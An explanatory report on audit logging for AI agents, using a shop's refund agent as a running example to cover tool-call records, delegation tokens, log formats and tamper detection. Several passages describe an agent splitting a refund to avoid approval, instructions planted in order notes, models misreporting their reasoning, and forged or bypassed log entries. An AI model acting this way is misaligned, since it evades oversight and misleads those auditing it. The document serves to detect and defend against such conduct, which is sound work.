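Collecting all this needn't slow the agent down noticeably. *Auditable Agents* reports a test of Aegis, a checkpoint that some of the same researchers built. Aegis records each call's full arguments, output, time and policy decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. These are the developers' own figures and don't include storing or searching the records.

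### Refused calls, retries and fallbacks

Suppose the payment service refuses the £350 refund and the agent, instead of waiting for approval, issues two refunds of £175. Both go through because each is below the threshold. A log of only successful calls would contain two ordinary refunds. The refused request is the clearest evidence that the agent got around the rule, and without it the shop might never think to apply the threshold to each order's total.

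A smaller request after a refusal can also be innocent. When the model entered £420 for a £42 kettle, the refusal helped it correct the mistake. An investigator needs the refused call, the error message and the call that followed to tell these cases apart. *Auditable Agents* describes a similar case, in which an agent queries customer records and sends an email after a policy check blocked an earlier version and a person approved the revised one. If the log contains only the query and the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules throughout or rewrote its message to get past the check.

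Each attempt at a tool call needs its own entry, linked to the one before. The entry for a retry should also record whether the harness repeated the call automatically or the model issued it again. Retries can duplicate an action even when the model makes no mistake. For example, a payment service might refund £42 but respond so slowly that the harness times out and sends the request again, so the customer receives £84. If the harness overwrites the first attempt with the second, the log shows only one refund.

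A fallback is a substitute that takes over when something fails, such as a second payment provider or a cheaper model. Fallbacks matter to an audit because the person who approved the agent's access to a tool, such as the head of customer service, may have had only the usual model in mind. If the log names only the requested model, an auditor can't tell that a different one responded.

The paper divides a run into phases, such as a first attempt, a wait for approval and a retry, and measures this kind of context by the share of phases that the record covers. A record with nine out of ten phases scores 0.9 whether the missing phase contained one step or 1,000, so a second measure adds up the length of what is missing. Neither measure shows whether a phase with no entries went unrecorded or never happened, so the paper suggests explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. The shop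 could similarly record each call with one entry before the tool runs and another when it finishes. If the system crashed during a refund, the unmatched first entry would show that money might have gone out.

How complete the log is also depends on which system writes it. The payment service can't log a call that the harness or a gateway refused, because the call never reached it. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) points out that a gateway can log only the traffic that passes through it. Tools that run inside the harness therefore need their own logging.

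### Why sampling suits traces and not audit records

A sample of traces is enough to find a slow service, but an auditor wants to know about particular refunds. If the shop keeps a random tenth of its records, there is a 90% chance that it has nothing on the refund a customer is disputing. Rare violations are also easy to miss. If three of the month's refunds broke the approval rule, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the shop would most likely conclude that nothing had gone wrong. Sampling at this rate reduces coverage, one of the measures above, to about 0.1, however good the remaining entries are.

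An accountant auditing refunds may examine only 50 out of 1,000, but she draws them from a complete list and can go back for the rest if she finds a problem. The shop can likewise have people review only a sample of its records, as long as it records every tool call.

### Four existing formats

The shop can build on a published format instead of inventing its own. Four examples show how much such a format would provide and how much the shop would have to add.

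OpenTelemetry is an open project that gives tracing software common names for the data it collects. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for running a tool. The conventions always require the operation's name, and they require an error type if the call fails. They recommend the tool's name, its description and a call identifier. They leave out the arguments and the result unless a developer opts in, because both may contain sensitive information. A shop that kept the defaults could learn that issue_refund ran, but not which order it refunded or how much. Separate spans for model calls have fields for both the model requested and the model that responded, which would show whether the system fell back to a different model.

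These choices make sense for the conventions' main purpose. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, perhaps because of a slow tool or a retry loop. An engineer can usually diagnose such a delay without knowing who approved a refund. The conventions have no field for an approval, and according to TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, nothing connects an approval to the action it authorised.

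The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository, where the work has continued since June 2026. According to Wang, whose employer sells a gateway for AI traffic, as of 21 August the repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. The fields described here come from the version before the move, and some may change.

Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* documents a log in actual use. Zscaler, a security company, provides an MCP server through which agents work with a customer's Zscaler account. The server writes one line when a call starts and another when it ends. In that format, the coffee machine refund would look like this:

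```
[TOOL CALL] issue_refund | args: {order_id: "61774", amount: 350}
[TOOL OK] issue_refund | 640ms | ok
```

Zscaler's log includes the arguments by default, except values whose names suggest a password or key, and it covers every tool the server offers. Zscaler also promises to treat any change in the layout as a breaking change, so programs that read the log should keep working. But the lines have no call identifier, so if two refunds run at once, a reader can't be sure which ending belongs to which refund. The lines also don't name the user, the agent or the model, and they contain only a summary of the result. For operations that need confirmation, the summary includes a token's identifier, but the format has no field for the person who confirmed. The log is off by default, and an administrator can switch it on or off while the server is running, so an hour without entries could mean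 that no agent called a tool or that the log was off.

The other two formats are drafts that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Submission gives a draft no official standing. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format specifically for auditing agents. Every record must contain an identifier, a time, the agent's version and one of five outcomes, including "denied" for refused calls. The model and the tool's version are optional. Records can also show that the agent referred a matter to a person or that a person overrode the agent, but no field is designed for the ordinary case in which a colleague approves a refund and it goes ahead unchanged.

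Sharif's draft protects privacy by storing only a hash of each call's arguments. The payment entry would contain a hash of "order 61774, £350" but not the amount itself, so an auditor couldn't check a £200 threshold from that entry alone. The draft requires organisations that need the original data to keep it in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier. The shop would need such a system. The version described here expired on 29 September 2026.

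The draft *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) has a narrower purpose, which is to help an agent decide whether to trust a tool based on how earlier calls went. Each receipt records the agent, the party that delegated the call, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, and whether the call succeeded. The standard failure types are timeout, validation and error, so unless a deployment adds its own type, a refund that a rule blocked could look the same as one that failed because the payment service crashed. The draft is informational, so it isn't intended to become a standard, and it expires on 21 December 2026.

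| Field | OpenTelemetry tool span | Zscaler log | Agent Audit Trail draft | XAIP Receipts draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | Recommended | No | Yes | No |
| Time | Start and end | Duration; clock time depends on the logging setup | Yes | Completion and duration |
| Agent and model version | Model only, on a separate span | No | Agent required, model optional | No |
| Tool name and definition version | Name and description recommended | Name only | Name required, version optional | Name only |
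| Arguments | Opt-in | Yes, with some values redacted | Hash only | Hash only |
| Policy decision | No | No | "Denied" outcome; optional reference to a rule | No |
| Approval | No | Confirmation token only | Referrals and overrides only | No |
| Result | Opt-in | Summary | Hash only | Hash only |
| Error | Type | Type and message | Code and message | Type |
| Parent call | Through the trace | No | Previous record in the session | No |

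None of the four would let the shop check its approval rule without additions. Building on OpenTelemetry is probably the most practical choice, since many organisations already collect its spans and developers can add their own fields. The shop would have to turn on the recording of arguments and results, exempt these spans from sampling, and add the policy decision and the approval. It should also record which version of the conventions it uses, or a renamed field could break its checks without anyone noticing.

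### Whether the model's reasoning belongs in the record

Before it calls a tool, a model may write what it is going to do and why. For the coffee machine, it might write that the customer's photo shows a cracked water tank, so a full refund is appropriate. Keeping this text can save an investigator a lot of time. If the model wrote that the order notes contained an instruction to refund a different order, she would know to check the notes for a planted instruction.

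However, the text is only evidence of what the model wrote. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so it has the harness write the audit records. If the model writes that a manager approved the refund, the shop still needs the approval itself. The cracked tank the model describes might not be in the photo either. The harness may also never receive some of the model's reasoning. Wang notes that tracing spans don't expose private reasoning, so a short explanation in the log may leave out what mattered.

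Stated reasoning is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for ruling it out. The shop has good reason to investigate if the model writes that two refunds of £175 will avoid the need for approval, but the agent may still have been trying to avoid approval if the model writes only that the customer asked for two payments.

Sharif allows a record to include a hash of the reasoning. The hash can confirm that a stored copy matches the original, but nobody can read the reasoning from it, so it is useful only if the organization keeps the text somewhere else.

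A record of what the model received is often more informative than the model's own explanation. In a long conversation, the harness may replace earlier messages with a summary to save space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on one of two mugs, and the harness summarizes this as a request to refund the order. The agent refunds both mugs, and its stated reasoning looks sensible. An investigator who can compare the summary with the original messages will find the mistake quickly.

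The paper tested this approach in 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults. Records of what the harness moved into and out of the model's context helped locate the causes and revealed violations that logs of tool calls alone did not. The shop should therefore prioritize keeping the conversation and any summary that replaced part of it. It can also attach the model's reasoning where available, in a store with restricted access because the reasoning may repeat customers' details. It shouldn't count the reasoning among the ten required fields or use it to decide whether a refund complied with the rules.

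## Showing on whose authority a call was made

The ten-field record of the £350 coffee machine refund contains the names of the agent and the colleague who approved the payment, but not the name of the customer who asked for it. An investigator could find the conversation through its identifier, but the record doesn't show whether the person in the chat had bought the machine.

Attribution means linking a tool call to the principals on whose authority it was made. For each call, an investigator must establish which program made it, whom the program was acting for, and who approved it. Here, refund-agent made the call, a customer asked for the refund, and the colleague listed as staff-17 approved it at 15:18. A small refund, such as one for £42, needs no individual approval and is covered only by the standing grant from the head of customer service. The shop therefore has to keep records of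 its standing grants as well as its individual approvals, or small refunds will seem to have been made without any human authority.

According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST told an industry conference that the baseline for trusting agents includes identifying them, distinguishing them from people and establishing the delegation.

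### What a shared account hides

Suppose the shop had put the agent, the stock-checking program and a few engineers' scripts under one account called shop-automation. The payment service would log the coffee machine refund like this:

```
15:20:05  account=shop-automation  refund  order=61774  amount=350  ok
```

As with any shared account, the log line doesn't show which program or person sent the request. The order number identifies who bought the machine, but that may not be the person who asked for the refund. The line doesn't record any approval either. An investigator could compare its timestamp with the harness's log, but that becomes guesswork when two programs act in the same second.

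If the agent has its own identity and the harness passes on the other names, the line could look like this instead:

```
15:20:05  agent=refund-agent  for=customer-8812  approval=a-311  refund  order=61774  amount=350  ok
```

With this log line, a program can now check whether customer-8812 bought the machine and use the approval's identifier to find staff-17. The payment service can write the line only if the request contains the names. The service also needs a reason to trust those names, because a faulty or compromised harness could put any customer's name in a request.

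### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an IETF standard, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When an agent impersonates someone, it receives that person's rights within some limits, and the service it calls can't distinguish the agent from the person. If staff-17 lent the agent a token in her own name and the agent refunded £350, the payment service would log that staff-17 had made the refund. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can detect that the agent is acting for somebody else.

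Impersonation can still control access reasonably safely. The standard allows limits on its scope and duration, or a token that works only once. A thief could do little with a token in staff-17's name that worked for a single refund. But the record would be false, because it would name staff-17 as the issuer of a refund that staff-17 only approved.

An agent sometimes makes calls on its own behalf, which is neither impersonation nor delegation. For example, it might run every night to retry refunds that failed for technical reasons. The record should explicitly mark these calls as the agent's own, because an empty "for" field could also mean that the harness lost the customer's name.

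### How token exchange works

To use delegation, the shop needs an authorization server, a program that issues tokens the shop's other systems trust. Suppose the customer logged in to the shop's website before opening the chat.

1. The website passes the harness the token that the authorization server issued to the customer at login.
2. The harness sends this token back to the authorization server as the `subject_token`, which identifies the party it is asking for. It adds refund-agent's own token as the `actor_token`, which identifies the party that will act. It also names the service it wants to call and the permissions it needs.
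3. The authorization server validates both tokens and checks its policy, for example on whether refund-agent may act for customers at all.
4. It issues a new token for the payment service that identifies both the customer and the agent.
5. The harness attaches the new token to the refund request. The payment service checks it and copies both identities into its record.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

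```json
{"iss": "login.shop.example",
 "sub": "customer-8812",
 "aud": "payment-service",
 "scope": "refund:create",
 "exp": 1772551264,
 "act": {"sub": "refund-agent"}}
```

Each entry in a token is called a claim. The `sub` claim identifies the customer, and the `act` (actor) claim identifies the agent. The `exp` claim gives the expiry time, here one minute after issue. The authorization server normally signs the token, so the payment service would detect a changed name.

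The agent's permission to move the shop's money comes from its own grant, because the customer has no such permission to lend. Her name limits the agent to her own orders. The exchange doesn't cover staff-17's approval, which the harness has to send separately. A customer who bought the machine without creating an account has no login token to exchange. The shop could email a code to the address on the order and issue a token for that order once she enters the code, although this proves only that she can read the mailbox.

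The standard leaves several choices open. The actor token is optional, and the authorization server decides whether the new token identifies both parties. A harness that sends only the customer's token may therefore get back one that doesn't identify the agent, which amounts to impersonation. The new token also isn't closely tied to the old ones, so if the shop cancels the customer's login token, the agent's token may keep working until it expires. That is a good reason to make the agent's token expire after a minute. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft that proposes fixes for such gaps, notes that the exchange standard leaves revocation to implementers.

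Vendors are building products on this mechanism. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a gateway that obtains credentials through the organisation's identity provider and records both the person and the agent with each decision. Because the credential identifies them separately, an organisation can give an agent less access than the person it acts for has. Traefik Labs says it has verified the exchange with two identity systems.

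### Linking several calls

A token shows who was behind one request, but a refund usually takes several. The harness can link them by creating a trace identifier when the customer's message arrives and attaching it to every later call. Each system writes the identifier in its own record and passes it on. Combined with each record's parent field, the identifier links the steps:

```
trace=t-5521  id=m-1     parent=none    customer-8812 asks for a refund
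trace=t-5521  id=c-7729  parent=m-1     lookup_order, succeeded
trace=t-5521  id=c-7730  parent=c-7729  issue_refund, refused
trace=t-5521  id=a-311   parent=c-7730  staff-17 approves £350
trace=t-5521  id=c-7731  parent=c-7730  issue_refund, succeeded
```

A search for t-5521 returns all the related log lines, even if they come from four different systems. The parent identifiers show how the steps depend on one another, even when the systems' clocks are out of sync.

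A trace identifier helps an investigator find records, but it doesn't prove that anyone authorised the call, because a program that has seen t-5521 can copy it into an unrelated request.

### Where the chain usually breaks

Suppose the agent has to check whether the courier damaged the coffee machine. It starts a sub-agent called delivery-checker, which queries the courier's tracking tool. The delegation chain runs from the customer to refund-agent, then to delivery-checker, then to the tool.

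Token exchange can represent this chain by placing one actor claim inside another. The outer actor is the one making the current request:

```json
{"sub": "customer-8812",
 "act": {"sub": "delivery-checker",
         "act": {"sub": "refund-agent"}}}
```

The chain can break at any link:

| Link | How it breaks | Who appears in the next system's record |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to refund-agent | The website recognises the customer by a cookie, but the harness calls every tool under the agent's own account | The agent, without the customer |
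| refund-agent to delivery-checker | The sub-agent borrows refund-agent's credentials | One agent instead of two |
| delivery-checker to the courier's tool | The courier gives the shop a single API key, a fixed secret that identifies only the shop | The shop, without either agent |
| The tool to the database behind it | The tool logs in to the database under its own service account | The tool alone |

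Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who responded to an IETF auditing proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which some links use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. A shop can change its own website and harness, but it can't make a courier accept delegation tokens. The shop therefore has to record its request to the courier, with the full chain and any reference number the courier returns.

The last program in a chain is usually the easiest to identify. *Auditable Agents* reports that the Aegis checkpoint records the program that made a call directly but not the full chain above it. The paper describes an agent that hands a task to another agent, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. If the log contains only the second agent's call, an auditor can't tell who started the task, or that the agent picked the add-on while running. In the shop, an auditor reading such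 a log might blame delivery-checker for querying the wrong parcel when refund-agent had given it the wrong order number.

The paper measures both the share of actions with a full chain and the average length of chain an auditor can recover. If the shop's records show only the last two principals in every chain of four, the share is 0 and the average length is 2. The shop then knows it has half of each chain and has to look for the earlier half.

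Chains that cross several companies also lack common rules. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exchange standard permits nested actors but doesn't define how systems should preserve, extend and validate them over successive exchanges. Two vendors could both follow the standard and still lose the record of each other's actors. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify actors by type, so a service may not be able to tell whether an actor is an agent or a person. Both documents are drafts, and McGuinness's expired on 1 November.

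### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own authority. The refund agent becomes one when a customer persuades it to look up a stranger's order. The agent has permission to read every order, so the lookup succeeds, and the log shows that the agent read an order, which it does hundreds of times a day.

Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes a May 2026 guide from six national cyber agencies: when an agent with too many privileges acts under a trusted identity, "the system produces audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection". Every entry is accurate, so a search for refused or unauthorised calls finds nothing.

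If the lookup carries a delegation token, the order database can refuse the request, and the refusal leaves evidence that the customer asked for somebody else's order. One such request might be a typing mistake, but 40 in an evening would be worth investigating.

Delegation tokens are less useful when someone other than the customer tricks the agent. Suppose somebody plants an instruction in the notes on customer-8812's order, and the model issues a refund she never asked for. The token is valid and the order is hers, so the payment service records that the agent acted on her behalf. Biometric Update reports that Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity verification, raised a similar concern at the conference where Galluzzo spoke. He said an agent may be able to show valid authentication even though nobody has verified what the user specifically intended. An auditor has to compare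 the call with what the customer wrote to find out that she didn't request the refund.

### An architecture that links intent to action

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to make that comparison across organisations. In one example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each company may have logs, but unless those logs are linked, the traveller can't show which of the three agents made the mistake.

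In the proposed architecture, each participant keeps its own record. The user's side records requests and approvals. The agent records its actions and any authority it passes to a sub-agent. Each service records the requests it receives, regardless of what the agent reports. If the agent's record shows a £35 refund and the payment service's record shows £350, an auditor can see that one of them is wrong. A single log written by the harness would contain only one of the two figures.

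A shared audit context links the records. It travels with each request, in a web header or a token, and contains the trace identifier, the previous step, the acting party, the party it acts for and the chain so far. No central system has to match up the records, because every participant uses the same identifiers. Kühlewind and Birkholz keep the signed chain, which proves authority, in the token's actor claim and put a simpler list in the audit context, where investigators can search it more easily.

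The architecture also treats authorization as something that changes during a task. Besides interactions, actions and delegations, it has a fourth type of record for changes in what a principal may do, such as a new grant, an extra approval, a narrower token, a revocation or an expiry. For the coffee machine, it might look like this:

```json
{"type": "authorization_transition",
 "trace_id": "t-5521",
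 "timestamp": "2026-03-03T15:18:40Z",
 "previous_state": {"refund_limit": 200},
 "new_state": {"refund_limit": 200, "order_61774_limit": 350},
 "trigger": "staff_approval",
 "actor": "staff-17"}
```

After the refund, another record would remove the extra permission. An auditor can replay these records in order and establish that at 15:20:04 the agent was allowed to refund £350 on this one order. If she looked only at the agent's current settings, she would see a £200 limit and might wrongly conclude that the agent had exceeded it.

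Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that the agent itself can't be trusted, and they prefer to have an independent service keep the records. They also permit each agent to have its own store, which requires more trust in the agent's operator. They acknowledge that the architecture can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the participants collude. For a small shop, the more ordinary problem is that its payment provider and courier would have to accept and store the audit context. Until they do, the shop can get much of the benefit by using the four record types in its own systems.

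The IETF has not endorsed the architecture. The 7 September version is a draft by two individuals, from Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, and it expires in March 2027. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a session aimed at forming a working group, the kind that writes IETF standards. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but later scheduled a "Birds of a Feather" session for its San Francisco meeting of 14–20 November. Heather Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, wrote about the discussions there. The IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes such a session as an initial discussion of a topic. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and gave half an hour to open discussion of what a group should cover.

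There is disagreement about whether a new group is necessary. Fossati (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, objected that the proposal seemed to overlap considerably with existing groups, including those responsible for OAuth and the identities of running software. Kühlewind and Birkholz present their architecture as combining those groups' standards. That partly answers the objection, because the actor claim already exists but the records of changing authorization don't. However, the existing groups could perhaps define those records too.

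### Recovering attribution when the logs are missing

People often copy an agent's answer into an email or a report without the logs that show which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could recover this information from the text alone.

A language model writes by scoring every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and choosing among those with high scores. In this method, each agent has a secret key that shifts the scores slightly in its own pattern, which readers shouldn't notice. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text and calculates how well each agent's pattern fits. The method marks a boundary between two agents' passages wherever the best-fitting agent changes.

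The researchers tried this with groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star around one central agent, or a tree. *Auditable Agents*, which shares some of its authors with the study, reports that the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The recovered passages scored 0.814 to 0.843 for overlap with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The method also recovered much of the order of the agents' passages, with a similarity of 0.912 to 0.949. That order doesn't show which agent instructed which, because the final text may not reflect how the agents communicated.

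Another test used transcripts of failed tasks to see whether the method could identify the agent responsible. With all the agents' names removed, it identified the right agent in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases, compared with 0 to 4.17% for the alternatives. These figures can't be compared directly with the token results, because finding the responsible agent also requires working out which step went wrong. Since the method was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, its answer might suggest where to start looking, but it couldn't support a finding against anybody.

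The method would do little for the shop. Every agent has to cooperate as it writes, and someone has to alter the model's scores, which a business that rents its model over the internet usually can't do. A call to issue_refund is also probably too short to contain a detectable pattern. Even if the method worked perfectly, the auditor would learn which agent wrote the request, but not which customer the agent served or who approved the request.

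### Traceable agents and privacy

The identifiers that let an auditor trace a refund could also threaten people's privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that different services could use them to correlate someone's activities. For example, a person might use agents to manage a medical condition, look for affordable housing and search for a job without telling an employer. If the requests share an identifier, the services could link them by combining their records. Agents may also reveal more than web browsing does, because an instruction to an agent can include the person's reasons. An airline can see from its website that someone looked at flights, but an agent might also tell the airline that she has a particular medical condition and needs to arrive in time for an interview.

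Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that the risk is real and note that companies already use ordinary tracing data to profile accounts. They suggest several protections. Participants could encrypt the chain's identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. Each service could receive a different identifier for the same person, so that services could not match their records. When a request leaves an organisation, the organisation could replace the whole chain with a meaningless code and keep the key to it. Prasad and colleagues include versions of their actor chain that disclose only some actors, or only the current one.

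Besides, many services don't need the person's identity at all. Flanagan observes that a service can establish an agent's authority to do something without learning who granted it. The courier, for example, needs to know that the shop may ask about a parcel, but not that customer-8812 has complained about a coffee machine. The shop can send a random reference with each query and privately record which customer each reference belongs to. If a dispute arises, the shop can look up the customer.

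This works well for the shop because the shop both holds the list and conducts the investigation. It works less well when the person who needs the answer does neither. The traveller with the business-class ticket would need the booking agency and the airline to reveal what their codes stood for, and one of them may be at fault and so have reason to refuse. Even with coded identifiers, the timing of the records can also reveal that an interaction took place.

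## Whether the record can be trusted

The shop can add the customer, the approval and the whole delegation chain to its record of the £350 refund, but it writes that record itself. A customer who says the money never arrived, or a payment provider that disputes the amount, may reasonably doubt the record.

A trustworthy record has three separate properties: each entry was true when the software wrote it, no entry is missing, and nobody has altered anything since. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows the first two from financial auditors, who call them occurrence and completeness.

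| Property | How it could fail for the coffee machine refund | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| True when written | The harness logs "refunded", but the payment failed | A record from another system that took part in the refund |
| Nothing missing | The agent made a second refund that has no log entry | A comparison with a log that every refund must reach |
| Not altered since | An engineer changes £350 to £150 a week later | Append-only storage, hash chains, signatures and copies held elsewhere |

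Protecting a record against alteration does not make it complete or accurate. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a harness for coding agents. They added a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. All 28 records correctly passed the hash-chain check, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

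Even a perfectly protected log can be false or incomplete. Zhao proves this for missing entries, under stated assumptions. Suppose the agent made three large refunds in March and a colleague approved only two of them. If the harness left out the third, its log would be identical to the log of a month with two refunds, both approved. An auditor who reads only that log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, so she can't conclude that every refund was approved. Signing the log or keeping a copy elsewhere doesn't help, because the signature and the copy would also be the same in both cases.

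Proving that the agent broke the rule is easier, because the auditor needs only one refund above £200 in the payment service's log and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include that refund.

### Four places to record a call

The shop could have the agent keep its own log, for example by giving the model a fourth tool called write_log. This log could include the model's stated reason for each refund, but it would be evidence only of what the model wrote. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent's chat interface logs that a user confirmed an email, but the firm's policy requires approval from its authorization server, which has none for that email. The email therefore broke the policy, even though the agent's own log showed no problem.

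The harness is better placed, because every request from the model passes through it. It can record refused calls, retries and the arguments it filled in. But it can't record what another program does with the agent's credentials, and after a timeout it may have no record of whether a payment went through. Ordinary design choices can also make it lose calls. Dai and colleagues found an example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply, requested a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the records lacked calls that the model had made, and nothing in them indicated a gap. Commercial products have had gaps too. Tony Redmond's *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Microsoft fixed a fault that had left some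 file data out of the audit records of its Copilot assistant.

A gateway can keep a log that the harness cannot edit. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) places one between agents and all their tool servers, where it logs every call, whether the call was allowed or refused, and a trace identifier. The gateway does not log calls that bypass it, such as a refund request that the harness sends straight to the payment service.

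The payment service records the money that moved, regardless of how the request arrived. Its records show little about why the money moved, because they don't include the conversation.

| Event | Agent's own log | Harness | Gateway | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated reason for a refund | If the model writes it | Yes | No | No |
| A call that the harness refuses | If the model writes it | Yes | No | No |
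| A call that the gateway refuses | If the model writes it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A refund through the gateway | If the model writes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A refund that the harness sends round the gateway | If the model writes it | If it logs the call | No | Yes |
| A refund by an engineer using the agent's credentials directly | No | No | No | Yes |

For a small shop, I would keep at least the harness's log and the payment service's log, because together they record the payments and the context in which the agent made them.

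 A gateway adds a log that neither the harness nor the payment provider controls.

### Comparing the gateway's log with the service's

Every refund that goes through the gateway should appear in both the gateway's log and the payment service's. The shop can match the two by call identifier at the end of each day. The result for 3 March might look like this:

| Call | Gateway's log | Payment service's log |
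|---|---|---|
| c-7702 | £42, order 58213, allowed | £42, order 58213 |
| c-7731 | £350, order 61774, allowed | £350, order 61774 |
| c-7760 | £60, order 61802, allowed | No entry |
| No identifier | No entry | £150, order 60310 |

The £150 refund bypassed the gateway, unless the gateway lost an entry. Perhaps the harness has an old setting that sends some requests directly to the payment service, or an engineer with the right to act as refund-agent sent money to a friend. The comparison doesn't show which of these happened. Similarly, in Zhao's teaching case, an agent's signed log verifies and contains three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. People can use the same account, so the agent may not have sent the fourth. To establish whether it did, the mail gateway would also have to log which program connected.

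The £60 refund needs a different explanation. The request may have failed on its way to the payment service, or it may still have been waiting when the shop ran the comparison. If the payment service lost its log for that hour, the missing entry doesn't show whether the customer got her money. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a separate problem, not as a broken rule.

Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison on coding agents. They kept a second log outside the harness, which captured everything the harness exchanged with the model and every process the harness started. In their cleanest test, they fixed the comparison rules before any of the runs. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations they had made to the harness's records. It reported no invented entries in 84 unaltered records, and in 15 of these it found calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

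Reading the harness's record carefully was much less effective. On another set of 115 altered records, the best AI reader detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote among three, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. It never succeeded with newly written text, but all 35 of its attempts to reuse a genuine sentence worked, because the rules only checked that the sentence appeared somewhere in the second log. A one-line change then limited each logged item to one match, and the comparison caught all 50 attempts in the next round. The shop needs the same rule, or somebody could hide a second £350 refund by copying the identifier c-7731.

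Whether a second log exposes tampering also depends on what it records. In another experiment, the harness changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before sending it to the model or recording it. The log of messages to the model therefore contained the same false result, but the log of processes showed the failure in all 11 runs where the test failed. Similarly, if the shop's harness reported a failed refund to the model as successful, the model would tell the customer that the refund had succeeded, and only the logs on the payment side would show the failure.

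These tests covered five coding harnesses, tasks of at most seven minutes and a single operator, so the detection rates may not apply to customer service. The method should transfer more easily, since a refund is simpler to match than a paragraph of text.

Comparing the two logs can reveal a bypass only after it has happened. To prevent one, the shop can give the payment credential only to the gateway, so that the payment service rejects direct requests, and block the harness's other network routes. Dai and colleagues confined 84 of their runs to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded. Different people should also administer the two logs, or one engineer could delete the record of a refund from both. Each tool needs its own second log: the mail server's log for send_email, and the database's access log for lookup_order.

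### What the Aegis tests support

*Auditable Agents* uses the Aegis checkpoint as its evidence that software can check and record tool calls before they run. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) explain in *AEGIS* that a plug-in in the harness catches each call and sends it to the Aegis gateway. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments, searches it for 22 suspicious patterns and applies the organisation's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.

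| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 14 agent frameworks supported | The plug-in fits many harnesses, though the paper gives no separate results for each |
| 48 attacks that the researchers selected | All blocked | Aegis catches these known techniques |
| 500 harmless calls | 6 flagged, or 1.2% | False alarms are uncommon for similar calls |
| 1,000 calls on a local installation | Median delay 8.3 milliseconds; 99% took under about 23 | The check is fast when the gateway is nearby |

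Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but this doesn't show that it would block every attack. Even a gateway that missed 6% of all attacks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of blocking 48 chosen at random. Yuan and colleagues instead drew theirs from documented techniques, which are also what the patterns look for, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss new kinds of attack.

All six false alarms were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. The false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on how often an agent makes such queries.

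The patterns would be of limited use to the shop because they match things like database attacks, shell commands and attempts to read password files. A wrongful refund contains only an order number and an amount, so the shop would depend on the policies it wrote itself. Blocking 48 attacks of other kinds is little evidence of how well those policies would work.

None of the tests measured whether Aegis's log was complete. Yuan and colleagues exclude calls that bypass the plug-in, so if a harness contacted the payment service directly, the call would not appear in the log. *Auditable Agents* says that independent replication would strengthen its case, since these are the developers' own tests.

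### Making alterations detectable

Append-only storage lets users add entries but not change or delete them. This stops an engineer with ordinary access from quietly editing the record of a refund, but an outsider still has to trust whoever runs the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about append-only logs run by the operator.

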